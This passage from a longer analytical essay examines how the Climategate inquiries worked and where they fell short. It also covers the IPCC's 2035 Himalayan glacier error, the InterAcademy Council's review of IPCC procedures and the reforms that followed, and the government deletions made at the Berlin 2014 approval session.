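The Institute of Physics had a better objection. It told the MPs that an inquiry limited to East Anglia was too narrow, because CRU's correspondents included researchers at other leading institutions who had helped to write the IPCC's reports. Lawson similarly called Russell's remit "a bit too CRU-centric". Penn State and the US inspectors general later examined some of the Americans, but nobody examined all the main correspondents together. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 but did not investigate individual authors. This gap does not change the findings about Jones and Briffa, but it means "the scientists were cleared" is true only of the few who were investigated.

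### Whom the inquiries heard

Montford's complaint that the MPs did not invite CRU's main critics to speak is partly unfair. The first witnesses at the hearing on 1 March were Lawson and Peiser, who ran the foundation that would publish Montford's report. But they were campaigners against climate policy and had little to do with the detailed disputes. Stephen McIntyre, Ross McKitrick, Douglas Keenan and David Holland, who had made the specific allegations, could only send written evidence, while Jones and Acton answered questions in person.

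Russell's panel interviewed only university staff and the two Review Editors, apart from preliminary talks with the police and the information regulator. Russell and colleagues argued that natural justice entitles people who may face adverse findings to a hearing, but not people who had merely sent in submissions. This is sound as a point about fairness to the accused, but an inquiry also has to find out what happened, and a well-informed complainant is often the person most likely to notice an incomplete answer.

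The critics did comment in writing. The panel asked the public to comment on its list of allegations and published two submissions from McIntyre, three from McKitrick and one from Montford. Following legal advice, it withheld Holland's submission, which it says it considered fully. This was unfortunate because Holland had made the information requests that prompted the worst emails about deletion.

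The MPs had recommended holding interviews in public wherever possible. Russell's panel held none in public and made no transcripts, though it did put its interview notes online. It explained that its conclusions rested on facts that others could check, not on testimony. That defence is reasonable for the temperature record but less convincing for Briffa's confidential emails to Eugene Wahl, where the panel had to judge Briffa's motives and readers might reasonably want to know how hard anyone had pressed him.

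Turnbull stresses Russell's absence from "the session" with Jones. Russell met Jones twice, in December and January, but left the interviews of 4 March and 9 April to colleagues with more technical knowledge. His absence from those interviews looks bad, though it's hard to see how it affected any finding.

A more serious problem is how the panel covered peer review. Before it began, it listed questions about three sets of emails. One was a March 2004 message in which Jones told Mann that he had rejected two papers "from people saying CRU has it wrong over Siberia". He wrote that he had gone "to town" in both reviews and hoped this had worked. The panel later examined three cases in detail, but these papers were not among them. It found no evidence that anyone had subverted peer review "in the three instances examined in detail", but people who cite the finding usually drop that qualification.

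Montford also says that the panel ignored advice about breaches of confidentiality from Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, whom it had asked for a paper on peer review. In that paper, included in the panel's appendix, Horton wrote that passing a manuscript to a third party without the editor's permission would be a "serious violation" of the process. He was describing journals in general and accused nobody at CRU. He also thought fierce argument over contested papers was fairly normal, and the panel adopted that part of his view.

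### The emails that nobody read

Nobody on any of the inquiries read the unpublished emails on CRU's backup server. Russell's panel tried to get access, but the university's lawyers thought that unrestricted access might break privacy law. After long negotiations, the university and the police agreed on a plan. The police's consultants would extract the mailboxes of key staff, and an independent analyst hired by the university would search them for relevant material in premises approved by the police. The university would black out the names of outsiders before the panel saw this material. The panel dropped the plan because of the time and cost.

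This matters less than it may seem for most of the allegations, because whoever released the emails presumably looked for the most damaging ones. The panel's analysis suggested that they had used more than a simple word search. The other emails would probably have added context and might well have helped CRU. The MPs thought that releasing all the emails would have allayed suspicion. In November 2011 someone published about 5,000 more.

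The archive was still the best evidence on whether emails had been deleted. A search of the backups could have shown which emails Jones and his colleagues once held about the IPCC report, and comparing these with their current mailboxes could have shown which were missing. Montford says the panel did not even ask its witnesses whether they had deleted emails. Russell later told MPs that asking them would have amounted to inviting them to admit a crime. That was a good reason for caution, and the police and the information regulator had their own inquiries to protect, but it was also a good reason to make no finding. The panel's finding of "no evidence" that anyone deleted emails after a request for them means little, because the panel had neither searched the archive nor asked.

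### Dissent in Parliament and the second report

Five of the committee's 14 members attended the meeting on 24 March 2010 that adopted the MPs' report, and one of them, the Labour MP Graham Stringer, voted against it. He wanted to replace the passage that cleared Jones over "hide the decline" with a statement that the committee had "not taken enough evidence" to decide. He also proposed that each of the university's inquiries should include a reputable scientist who doubted that humans were changing the climate. The chair did not vote, and the other three members outvoted Stringer each time. The sentence saying that Jones's scientific reputation "remains intact" was a late addition by another MP, Evan Harris, and passed by three votes to one.

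Stringer's point about evidence was fair. A committee that had held one hearing and passed the detailed questions to two other inquiries could reasonably say little more than that it had seen nothing to convict Jones. His proposal for a sceptic on each panel is harder to judge. A sceptic might have made the result more convincing to people who distrusted CRU, and might have noticed the missing Siberian papers. But the proposal would also have treated a dispute about conduct as one about global warming, and the two sides might have written separate reports.

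After the election, a new committee returned to the subject. It questioned Oxburgh in September 2010 and Russell and Acton in October, and reported in January 2011. The MPs accepted much of what Montford had said about process. They were unhappy that Oxburgh's panel had not reassessed the science, although the university had led their predecessors to expect it would, and they contrasted the panel's report of a few pages with Russell's much longer one.

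The MPs were also dissatisfied at having to rely on Acton's spoken assurance about the deleted emails. He told them that the scientists denied deleting the messages and that the university could still produce them. The denial seems inconsistent with Jones's own claim in 2008 to have "deleted loads of emails". Even so, the MPs thought both panels' recommendations were sensible and said it was time to carry them out and move on. They had no new evidence against CRU's science, but they did little to settle the deletion question, which their predecessors had wanted resolved "conclusively".

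Outside Parliament, opinion did not divide neatly between believers and sceptics. Hans von Storch, a German climatologist, had told the MPs in a joint statement with a British colleague that the emails gave no grounds to doubt the thermometer record. But in August 2010 he said that British inquiries had swept things under the carpet and "blew an opportunity to restore trust". George Monbiot, a newspaper columnist who wanted strong action on climate change, called for Jones's resignation soon after the story broke. He later decided in *Filth and Fury* (Monbiot, 2010) that Jones should stay, "but only just". In *The Muir Russell report* (Gavin and Mike, 2010), published on their website, Michael Mann and a colleague welcomed Russell's report as "surprisingly thorough", though Mann was hardly neutral.

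Turnbull called the three British reports "more Widgery than Saville". Lord Widgery's inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Northern Ireland in 1972, took weeks and largely cleared the soldiers, while Lord Saville's took 12 years and blamed them. The comparison is heavy-handed, but it expresses the worry that respectable people running a quick inquiry tend to believe other respectable people. Montford's case is strongest where that worry applies. He wrote that nothing in his report implied anyone's guilt or innocence, which readers on both sides have tended to forget.

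### The American inquiries

Penn State's inquiry had the same weakness as East Anglia's, since the university was judging one of its own professors, Michael Mann. In February 2010, three administrators dismissed the charges that he had falsified data, deleted emails and misused confidential information. Five professors then considered whether he had departed from accepted scientific practice, and cleared him of that too. They interviewed a prominent sceptic, Richard Lindzen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When he said he was amazed that the university had already dismissed the other charges, the committee steered him back to the one it was considering.

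The EPA also had an interest in the outcome. Ten petitions, including ones from the state of Texas and the coal company Peabody Energy, asked it to reconsider the finding on which it based its regulation of greenhouse gases, and granting them would have put that regulation at risk. The agency's staff reviewed the emails and the petitioners' scientific claims at length and denied all ten petitions. They published their reasoning on each claim, so readers can check it without having to trust the agency.

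The Commerce Department's inspector general had less reason to be lenient, because Senator James Inhofe, who had called global warming a hoax, had requested the inquiry. He investigated NOAA, which ran one of the archives that Russell's panel had used to test CRU's temperature record. He found no evidence in the emails that NOAA had improperly manipulated its data, but he faulted how the agency had handled some requests for information.

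The National Science Foundation's inspector general reviewed Penn State's handling of the case and thought the university should have questioned Mann's critics about the charge of falsifying data. Investigators from the inspector general's office therefore questioned the critics, and also interviewed Mann and other experts. They closed the case in August 2011 without finding misconduct. Of the seven inquiries, this one came closest to what Montford had asked for, because the investigators did not work for Mann's university and heard both sides. But it covered only Mann, so it could not settle whether anyone at East Anglia had deleted emails to keep them from David Holland.

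## The Himalayan glacier error and the 2010 review of IPCC procedures

While Russell's panel was starting work on the emails, the IPCC had to admit a mistake in its 2007 report. The chapter on Asia, in Working Group II's volume on the impacts of climate change, stated that glaciers in the Himalaya were receding faster than any others in the world. It added that if the earth kept warming at the current rate, the likelihood of these glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The forecast was alarming because China, India and their neighbours use the meltwater for irrigation. It was also wrong, and the IPCC's existing procedures should have kept it out of the report.

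### Where 2035 came from

*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010), a letter to the journal *Science*, traced the claim to its source. The chapter had relied on a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* news story about an unpublished study by the glaciologist Syed Hasnain. The study did not compare the Himalaya with other regions and gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. Nobody along the chain seems to have checked the study.

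The chapter's next sentence, which had a different source, forecast that the glaciers' total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres, so the larger figure probably referred to all the world's glaciers and ice caps. Cogley and colleagues found what looks like the original forecast in a 1996 document, which gives the date as 2350. Someone had apparently miscopied the year.

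A simple calculation would have exposed the error. For the Himalayan glaciers to vanish by 2035, they would have had to lose ice 25 times faster after 1999 than they had over the previous four decades. The IPCC also had experts it could have asked. As RealClimate (2010) pointed out, Working Group I's volume contained a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice. Georg Kaser, who helped write that chapter, was among those who later exposed the mistake. The Asia chapter could have used Working Group I's projections instead of WWF's.

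### The warnings

Several reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. One doubted that it applied to the very large glaciers of the Karakoram range, some of which seemed to be growing. Another pointed out that the glaciers could not vanish by 2035 and still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year, a contradiction that took no knowledge of glaciers to see. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but the date stayed in the published report.

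Reviewers sent about 1,550 comments on the two drafts of the Asia chapter, so the ones about the glaciers were easy to miss. That total is according to figures in *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of IPCC procedures by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies. The Council concluded that the chapter's authors had not adequately considered some of the glacier comments and had not fully explained why they rejected them. The chapter's Review Editors were responsible for making sure the authors did both, but did not insist on it.

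Kaser says that he also wrote to Murari Lal, one of the chapter's lead authors, a few months before publication to warn him of the error. Lal said that he never received the letter. Both accounts come from a *Daily Mail* article reproduced in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), and nobody seems to have settled which is right. The newspaper also quoted Lal as saying that the authors had included the date to push politicians into acting, which would have been a serious breach of the rule on neutrality. Lal denied saying this. The passage looks more like carelessness, since authors who deliberately chose a frightening date are unlikely to have put a contradictory sentence next to it.

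### The chair's defence and the correction

The claim came under public attack in November 2009, when India's environment ministry published a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina that disputed the alarm about the glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair since 2002, reportedly dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". He had repeated the 2035 date himself, in good faith according to Cogley and colleagues. Raina's paper had its own weaknesses. It suggested that the glaciers were responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago, which Cogley and colleagues thought was as mistaken as the 2035 date. Pachauri would still have done better to check the IPCC's date.

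By January he had few defenders on this point. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said that the forecast was "not based on an iota of scientific evidence", as The Independent reported. The next day, Pachauri told reporters in Abu Dhabi that even if "we slipped up on one number", the evidence of what was happening to the climate remained overwhelming, according to AFP (2010). He was right, because no estimate of global warming depended on the Himalayan date. But his answer did not explain how the error had got past the authors, the reviewers and the Review Editors, and readers could not tell whether other errors had too.

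In a one-page statement on 20 January 2010, the IPCC's leaders called the estimates "poorly substantiated", admitted that the authors had not applied the required standards of evidence, and expressed regret (IPCC 2010). They did not say outright that the date was wrong or where it had come from. Half of the statement defended the broader conclusion that shrinking glaciers and snow would reduce water supplies in regions where more than a sixth of the world's people lived. The IPCC traced the error to one paragraph of the chapter and its repetition in a technical summary. Governments do not approve either text line by line, so the date had not been through the IPCC's strictest check.

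### The Dutch check of the regional chapters

The IPCC's 2007 report also gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55 per cent. The correct figure is 26 per cent, with another 29 per cent at risk of flooding from rivers. This error gave the Dutch government its own reason to look for others, and it asked the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency to check all the regional chapters of Working Group II's volume, including the one on Asia. The agency acknowledged that it had supplied the incorrect Dutch figure itself.

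In July 2010 the agency reported a few more mistakes, including one about fisheries in Africa, but none that undermined the IPCC's main conclusions about regional impacts. Its more important criticism was that the summaries mostly listed the most serious harms, said little about milder outcomes or possible benefits, and did not make this choice clear to readers. The summaries focused on serious harms because a government planning flood defences, for example, needs to know how bad things could get. But a reader who took such a list for a balanced picture would have overestimated the harm, even if every item on it was accurate.

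This criticism is more relevant to the rule against prescribing policy than the glacier error is. Anyone can correct a wrong date, but a list of worst cases makes strong action look more urgent than a full account would, even if every sentence in it is true. Telling readers what the list was for would have avoided the problem.

### Who reviewed the IPCC

At a UN meeting in Bali in late February 2010, environment ministers backed an independent review. On 10 March the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council to carry it out. The terms of reference, *Independent Review of the IPCC Assessment Process*, gave neither the IPCC nor its two parent organisations any control over the work, although one of the parents, the UN Environment Programme, signed a $950,000 contract to pay for it.

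The Council appointed 12 unpaid members under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They met three times between May and July, sent out a questionnaire that anyone could answer online, and took evidence from more than 400 people. They had about four months, because governments wanted the results for a meeting in October. Twelve outside experts then commented on the draft. One of them, Sir Brian Hoskins, had been a Review Editor for the 2007 assessment, a role the review covered.

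The Council heard critics of the IPCC in person, avoiding a fault of the British inquiries into the emails, which had questioned the scientists in person but mostly heard their critics in writing. John Christy, a climatologist, told one of its meetings that lead authors did not always cite alternative views. The Council took up the point and recommended that authors document that they had considered a range of views. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who had criticised the IPCC's neutrality and its choice of authors, took part in another meeting. Like Russell's panel, the Council did not examine the science, so its verdict that the IPCC's process had been "successful overall" is a judgement about how the organisation worked.

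### Management and money

The Council thought the IPCC had outgrown its management. Between the first assessment and the fourth, the number of authors tripled and the reports became four times as long, but the full plenary still took all major decisions, usually once a year. The Council recommended a small Executive Committee to act between plenaries, with three members from outside the IPCC, at least some of them from outside climate science. It also wanted a senior scientist as Executive Director to run the secretariat.

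The IPCC set up the Executive Committee in 2011 but filled it with its own chair, vice-chairs and working group leaders, and it did not create the post of Executive Director. The committee made quick decisions easier, but it lacked the outside members whom the 2010 review had proposed to make decisions more credible. As a result, the people who handle a complaint about an IPCC report are still colleagues of the people who wrote it.

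The Council also wanted a new chair for each assessment, according to a post republished by the NZ Herald. Pachauri, who was in his second term, said that any decision about him would have to wait for the next plenary. Governments later generally limited the IPCC's leaders to one term but allowed exceptions. They let Pachauri finish the fifth assessment, and he stayed until 2015.

By then newspapers had also attacked Pachauri's finances. In December 2009 the *Sunday Telegraph* suggested that he had profited from posts with companies that stood to gain from climate policy. The Energy and Resources Institute, a Delhi research institute that he also ran, asked the accountants KPMG to examine the payments. KPMG found that the companies had paid the institute, not Pachauri, and found no evidence that he had gained personally. In August 2010 the newspaper apologised, saying that it had not meant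 to suggest he was corrupt and accepting that he had not made millions.

KPMG's work answered the charge of personal enrichment, although the institute had commissioned it, much as the University of East Anglia had commissioned Russell's review. Outside posts were still a reason for concern, because a chair whose institute depends on money from energy companies and banks has an interest in how they fare, even if he receives none of it personally. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy that would have required him to declare such ties, and the Council recommended one covering the IPCC's leaders, authors, Review Editors and technical staff.

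Governments adopted the policy in May 2011 and the procedures for applying it that November. A conflict of interest is any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity, or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before an appointment, the candidate fills in a form declaring relevant interests.
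2. The leaders of the working group examine the forms of authors and Review Editors. A separate committee examines those of the IPCC's elected officials.
3. If they find a conflict, they ask whether the candidate can end it, for example by giving up a post. If not, the IPCC does not appoint the candidate, except in rare cases where an author is irreplaceable and the IPCC can manage and disclose the conflict.
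4. People who are appointed update their declarations every year.

Holding a strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest if the person has nothing to gain from it. This is sensible, since a ban on opinions would exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject, and the IPCC tries to balance opinions when it chooses author teams. But the disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders must trust that IPCC officials judged them properly.

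### Who speaks for the IPCC

The IPCC's leaders can break the rule against prescribing policy through what they say outside its reports. In August 2009 Pachauri told an interviewer that as chair he could take no position on cutting carbon dioxide in the air to 350 parts per million, but that "as a human being" he fully supported the goal. He was open about the difference between his roles, but the interviewer had come to him because he chaired the IPCC, so readers could reasonably take his view as the scientists' advice.

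The Council did not analyse that interview in its summary, but it noted that critics had accused the IPCC's leaders of advocating particular policies, and it warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It recommended guidelines on who could speak for the organisation and how. It also wanted faster answers to criticism, which the IPCC had needed in the glacier affair.

In 2012 governments adopted a communications strategy under which the chair and vice-chairs speak for the IPCC as a whole, and the leaders of each working group speak for that group's reports. They are to present the facts and avoid statements that could sound like advocacy. Authors may still give their own views if they make clear that they are not speaking for the IPCC. The strategy would presumably have stopped Pachauri from giving his answer about 350 parts per million. But almost any comment on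 climate can sound like advocacy to someone, so the strategy may also discourage leaders from explaining findings that are inconvenient for one side.

Press releases are harder to police, though journalists may read little else. In November 2011 a member of the IPCC's task group on procedures proposed that governments should approve the release accompanying each summary. The group shared the member's concern about balance but did not think the idea was feasible, and left the matter to the communications strategy (IPCC, 2011). Line-by-line approval of the summary already takes up the plenary's time, and a negotiated press release would probably be unreadable.

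### Comments and sources

Reviewers sent 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 assessment, and authors had to document a response to every one, including those about punctuation. The Council proposed that Review Editors pick out the most important issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer these in detail, other substantive comments briefly, and editorial ones not at all. This process might well have caught the 2035 date, since an editor looking for contradictions would have had good reason to rank it among the most important issues.

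The IPCC dealt with this recommendation in a guidance note for the fifth assessment and raised the maximum from two Review Editors per chapter to four. It did not add the list of important issues to the editors' duties in its formal procedures. The Council had also pointed out that the review was not truly independent, because the scientists in charge of a volume chose its Review Editors, and suggested that a separate group could oversee the review. The IPCC (2011) procedures still let the leaders of each working group choose the editors, and one of those leaders normally serves as an editor.

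Before the glacier error, the IPCC already required authors to check the quality of grey literature and mark it in the reference list as not peer-reviewed. The Council considered this rule adequate but found that authors often ignored it and that very few references carried the label. It rejected calls to ban grey literature. In the 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in Working Group I's volume, but only 59 per cent in Working Group II's and 36 per cent in Working Group III's. Much of the knowledge about adapting farms or running power stations is in reports by governments, companies and international agencies.

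The IPCC tightened one part of the rule and loosened another. Since 2011, it has barred authors from using blogs, social networking sites, broadcasts or personal communications as sources, and it generally does not accept newspapers and magazines. But it dropped the label that the Council had wanted it to enforce, and all sources now go into the reference section together. It also did not ban reports by campaign groups, although many people who answered the Council's questionnaire thought them unsuitable. An author today could not cite the *New Scientist* story, but could still cite WWF's report of it after checking its quality. The old rule also required this check, which matters more than the list of forbidden sources, but nobody made it in 2007.

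The IPCC more fully accepted the Council's advice on choosing people. It wrote criteria for selecting authors and participants in scoping meetings, and its officials must report on how they applied the criteria. Author teams for regional chapters can include experts from outside the region when their contribution is essential. This rule would have made it easier to put a leading glaciologist from another continent on the Asia chapter.

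### Correcting a published report

When the glacier error came to light, the IPCC had no agreed procedure for correcting a published report. Its Bureau discussed one in May 2010, before the Council had reported, and Working Group II's leaders drafted it, according to a paper the IPCC put to governments that October (IPCC, 2010). Governments adopted the final version in May 2011 and later extended most of its deadlines from two weeks or a month to two months (IPCC, 2013).

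The protocol covers errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had when they wrote the report. Nobody can use it to add later research or to reopen a difference of opinion. An alleged error in a chapter goes through these steps:

1. The IPCC's secretariat records the claim and sends it to the current leaders of the working group that produced the report.
2. The leaders decide whether the claim deserves action. If they all agree that it does not, they close the case. If even one of them thinks it does, they consult the chapter's original coordinating authors.
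3. If the authors accept that they made an error, they write a correction, with help from at least two outside experts if they lack the expertise. The working group's leaders approve it and the IPCC publishes it.
4. If the authors do not accept the error, they explain why in writing, and a small review group that includes two of the working group's elected officials considers the case. If this group disagrees with the authors and they cannot settle the matter, the IPCC's chair appoints a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter.
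5. If they still cannot agree, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum", which describes the alleged error and says that a later assessment will have to resolve it.

Governments or the Executive Committee must also approve any correction to the Summary for Policymakers, because governments approved the original wording. In every case, the secretariat must tell the person who complained what the outcome was. IPCC (2024) still describes essentially the same process.

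A warning like the one Kaser says he sent would now go to an official address and be recorded, so nobody could later dispute whether it had arrived. The authors would probably have acknowledged the error at the third step, since the miscopied date was impossible to defend. The protocol would work less well for an error that suited everyone in charge, because outsiders become involved only if the leaders think a claim deserves action, and a person whose claim they unanimously reject cannot appeal. The IPCC does correct itself regularly. Its *Errata* page lists corrections to every volume of the 2007 assessment and of the two since, and one to a report from 1995.

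### Confidence and likelihood

The glacier passage also misused the IPCC's calibrated language by calling a likelihood "very high", a term from neither of the IPCC's scales. In 2007 the IPCC used "very likely" for the probability of an outcome and "very high confidence" for how sure authors were of a finding. The Council found a wider problem in Working Group II's summary, which reported high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them and in others that were too vague to be wrong.

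The working groups had also used different scales for describing uncertainty. The Council wanted all three to describe how much evidence they had and how far experts agreed, and to add probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. The IPCC's 2010 guidance for the fifth assessment largely followed this recommendation, and the 2011 procedures instruct authors to use that guidance.

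Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement among the studies as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, on a scale from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. The new guidance expresses confidence in words, whereas in 2007 "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being right.

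If the authors have enough confidence and can estimate a probability, they may add a likelihood term:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

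The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97 per cent is also "likely", but authors normally choose the most precise term they can support.

Authors using this system would probably have dropped the 2035 claim. The evidence was a single unpublished study that gave no date, which is "limited" at best. Agreement was low, because the claim conflicted with measured rates of melting and with Working Group I's own chapter. With those two ratings, authors would have had to report very low confidence and would have had no basis for a probability. But the system only works if authors look at the evidence and rate it honestly, and the authors in 2007 had not looked at Hasnain's study.

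A sound finding, by contrast, is Working Group I's 2013 judgement that it was "extremely likely" that human activity had caused more than half of the rise in global surface temperature between 1951 and 2010. The outcome is well defined, with a quantity, a threshold and dates. Many studies using different methods had reached the same result, so the group could put the probability at 95 per cent or more.

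Readers may not interpret these terms as the IPCC intends. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers what probability each of several sentences from the 2007 assessment conveyed. People gave "very likely" a probability well below the 90 per cent that the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" a probability well above 10 per cent. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions did not help much. Their estimates were closer to the intended values when the sentence itself contained the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)". A later study by Budescu and others found the same pattern in 24 countries.

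Readers of the IPCC's reports will therefore tend to think the scientists are less sure than they are, which is the opposite of the exaggeration critics of the glacier passage complained about. The IPCC kept the words for likelihood in the sentences of its 2013 summary and put the percentages in a footnote.

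## Government approval of the summary: Berlin, 2014

Governments agreed to that footnote, as they do to every line of a Summary for Policymakers. Because all of them must agree, they have a good deal of power over what a summary leaves out. They used it most visibly in Berlin in April 2014, when they removed graphs comparing emissions by countries' income and cut most of a section on international cooperation.

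### How governments approve a summary

The scientists who co-chair a working group are responsible for drafting the summary of its report. Governments comment on the draft in writing, then go through it line by line in a session that lasts several days. If the delegates cannot agree on a passage, the co-chairs can set up a contact group, a smaller closed meeting in which interested delegates and some of the authors look for wording that the full session will accept.

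Besides approving the summary and accepting the chapters, governments endorse some texts in an intermediate way, which the IPCC procedures of 2011 call adoption:

| Term | What governments do | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report; the overview chapters of reports on counting emissions |
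| Acceptance | Endorse the text as a whole | The chapters and the Technical Summary |

The Technical Summary is a digest of up to about 100 pages. As Livingston explains, the authors write it alone, and governments accept it along with the chapters.

The procedures also state that the coordinating authors "should be consulted" to make sure that the Summary for Policymakers agrees with the full report. This is not a veto, but in practice authors have something close to one. According to *Policy directed by science*, published by Brazil's national panel on climate change (PBMC), governments propose changes at the session and the scientists responsible for the passage decide on them. Raman, in *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, also describes delegates and authors agreeing on the final wording. Raman works for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries,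 and hers is the most detailed account of Berlin from their side.

Authors can therefore stop a government from inserting a claim that the chapters don't support, but they can't make a government keep one that the chapters do support, because a summary can omit an important finding without contradicting the report. The consensus rule adds to this imbalance. A sentence stays in only if no government holds out against it, so the easiest way to end a late-night argument is to delete the sentence.

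After the session, authors may have to change the full report to match the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing. The Panel then accepts the summary at a plenary session but cannot alter it, because every government was free to take part in approving it.

### Emissions by income

Working Group III met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve the summary of its report on mitigation. The official record, IPCC (2014), lists 260 delegates from 107 countries. The report and its annexes ran to about 2,000 pages, and the summary to 33. Many delegates were thinking about the next climate treaty, because governments were due to conclude it in Paris in December 2015 and would use the IPCC's findings in the negotiations.

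Those negotiations took place under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which divides countries into two main groups. The industrialised countries, listed in Annex I, accepted stronger duties to cut emissions than the others. By 2014 many rich countries thought this division was outdated. China still had the lighter duties, as did Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which were richer than some Annex I countries.

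The draft summary used the World Bank's four income categories (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high), rather than the treaty's groups, to show how emissions had grown between 1970 and 2010. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, reports that the emissions of industrialised countries had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries had risen rapidly in the last decade. In *Science* that July, David Victor, a political scientist and one of the report's authors, wrote with his colleagues that the participation of non-industrialised countries in future agreements was "essential" because their emissions had soared.

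China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and at least ten other developing countries objected to the categories. Raman reports several reasons. Some delegates said the method was unsound because countries move between income groups over time, but the authors had kept each country in one group for all 40 years. They also said that the IPCC normally grouped countries by region or as developed and developing. Some said openly that the graphs would hurt their countries in the treaty talks by splitting the developing countries into separate classes.

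A made-up example shows how much the choice of groups matters. Suppose the world has one rich country and two poor ones. The rich country emits 100 units in both 1970 and 2010, and the poor countries each emit 10 units in 1970. By 2010, one of the poor countries has industrialised and reached an upper-middle income, and it emits 50 units. The other is still poor and emits 15.

| How the countries are grouped | Emissions in 1970 | Emissions in 2010 |
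|---|---|---|
| Developed and developing | Developed 100, developing 20 | Developed 100, developing 65 |
| By income in 2010, with the groups fixed | High 100, upper-middle 10, low 10 | High 100, upper-middle 50, low 15 |
| By income in each year | High 100, low 20 | High 100, upper-middle 50, low 15 |

Every number in the table is correct, and each row has the same world total, 120 units in 1970 and 165 in 2010. If countries change groups as their incomes change, the low-income group seems to cut its emissions from 20 units to 15, although neither poor country cut anything. Keeping the groups fixed avoids this absurdity but creates a milder problem, because the upper-middle-income group then consists of the country that got richer by burning more fuel. The group's steep rise is therefore partly a result of how it was chosen.

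The objectors therefore had a point that assigning countries permanently to a group can distort the results, but their preferred categories have the same problem. The treaty's list of industrialised countries dates from the 1990s and has hardly changed since. One of the regional groups the objectors recommended consists of the countries that belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in 1990.

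Grouping countries as developed and developing also favours a negotiating position. In the example, it hides the industrialising country's growth by combining its emissions with those of a country whose emissions barely rose, which suits a government that wants to keep its lighter duties. Grouping by income makes the industrialising country stand out, which suits a government that wants it to do more. A graph of all emissions since the industrial revolution would make the developed countries look worst. None of these graphs recommends a policy, and an author could choose any of them in good faith, but a government that saw only one would get a particular idea of who ought to act.

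The developed countries understood this as well as the developing ones did. The European Union, the United States, Japan and others defended the income groups as "sound science" and said the matter was not political. But according to Raman, some of them also called the data the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations. She is not neutral, and this detail is hard to confirm because the meeting was closed. It is plausible, though, because governments rarely spend five days defending a graph for scientific reasons alone.

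### What the governments removed

A contact group discussed the income categories from the third day of the session to the last. Sweden suggested a footnote to meet the objections, and the Netherlands offered modified text that kept the categories. The objectors refused both, and pointed out that governments had removed similar categories from Working Group II's summary in Yokohama the month before. The delegates eventually deleted the text and graphs. The Netherlands and some of the authors then tried to have the summary refer readers to the parts of the full report that used the categories, but the objectors blocked that too.

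The categories stayed in the Technical Summary and in several of the chapters, where governments could not delete them line by line. Thirteen delegations recorded reservations about them when the Panel accepted the report, with Saudi Arabia speaking first. Six of the written statements, including those of Qatar and the Bahamas, are nearly identical, so the objectors had evidently coordinated. In the shared text, the governments state that the categories may compromise the "scientific integrity and robustness" of the work and that they will not consider themselves bound to use them.

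Bolivia was more candid, accepting in the Spanish version of its statement that classifying countries by income is appropriate for scientific results and rejecting it only for political decisions. Egypt complained that the categories did not match the UNFCCC's. Neither government claimed to have found a scientific error. The reservations are in the annexes to the meeting's record, so someone who reads only the report will not learn that 13 governments disputed its categories.

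### Stavins's complaint

The section on international cooperation lost even more of its text. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on the subject with Zou Ji, sent the co-chairs a letter about the session on 17 April and later published it. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, says the plenary first turned to his section at about ten o'clock on the last Friday night. The delegates would not work through it in plenary, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to produce something acceptable. The plenary approved the result at about three in the morning, with almost 75 per cent of the draft removed, including nearly all the explanations and examples.

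Stavins complained that governments had demanded changes on "purely political, as opposed to scientific bases", and some of the other lead authors joked that the document should be called the Summary *by* Policymakers. Stavins didn't blame any one country or the delegates personally, because nearly all the delegates, from rich and poor countries, rejected any text that might weaken their position in the treaty talks. Several had introduced themselves as negotiators in those talks. He thought this created an "irreconcilable conflict of interest", since the section assessed research on agreements they and their colleagues had negotiated.

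One dispute in this section concerned the standing of the UNFCCC. The draft called it "the central multilateral forum" for addressing climate change. China, Brazil, the Maldives and others wanted the word "primary", but the United States rejected it, saying that other bodies also had a role. The delegates had not agreed after 45 minutes, and the question went to the contact group with the rest of the section. The final wording was "the main multilateral forum focused on addressing climate change". The choice between "central", "primary" and "main" probably makes little difference to a reader.

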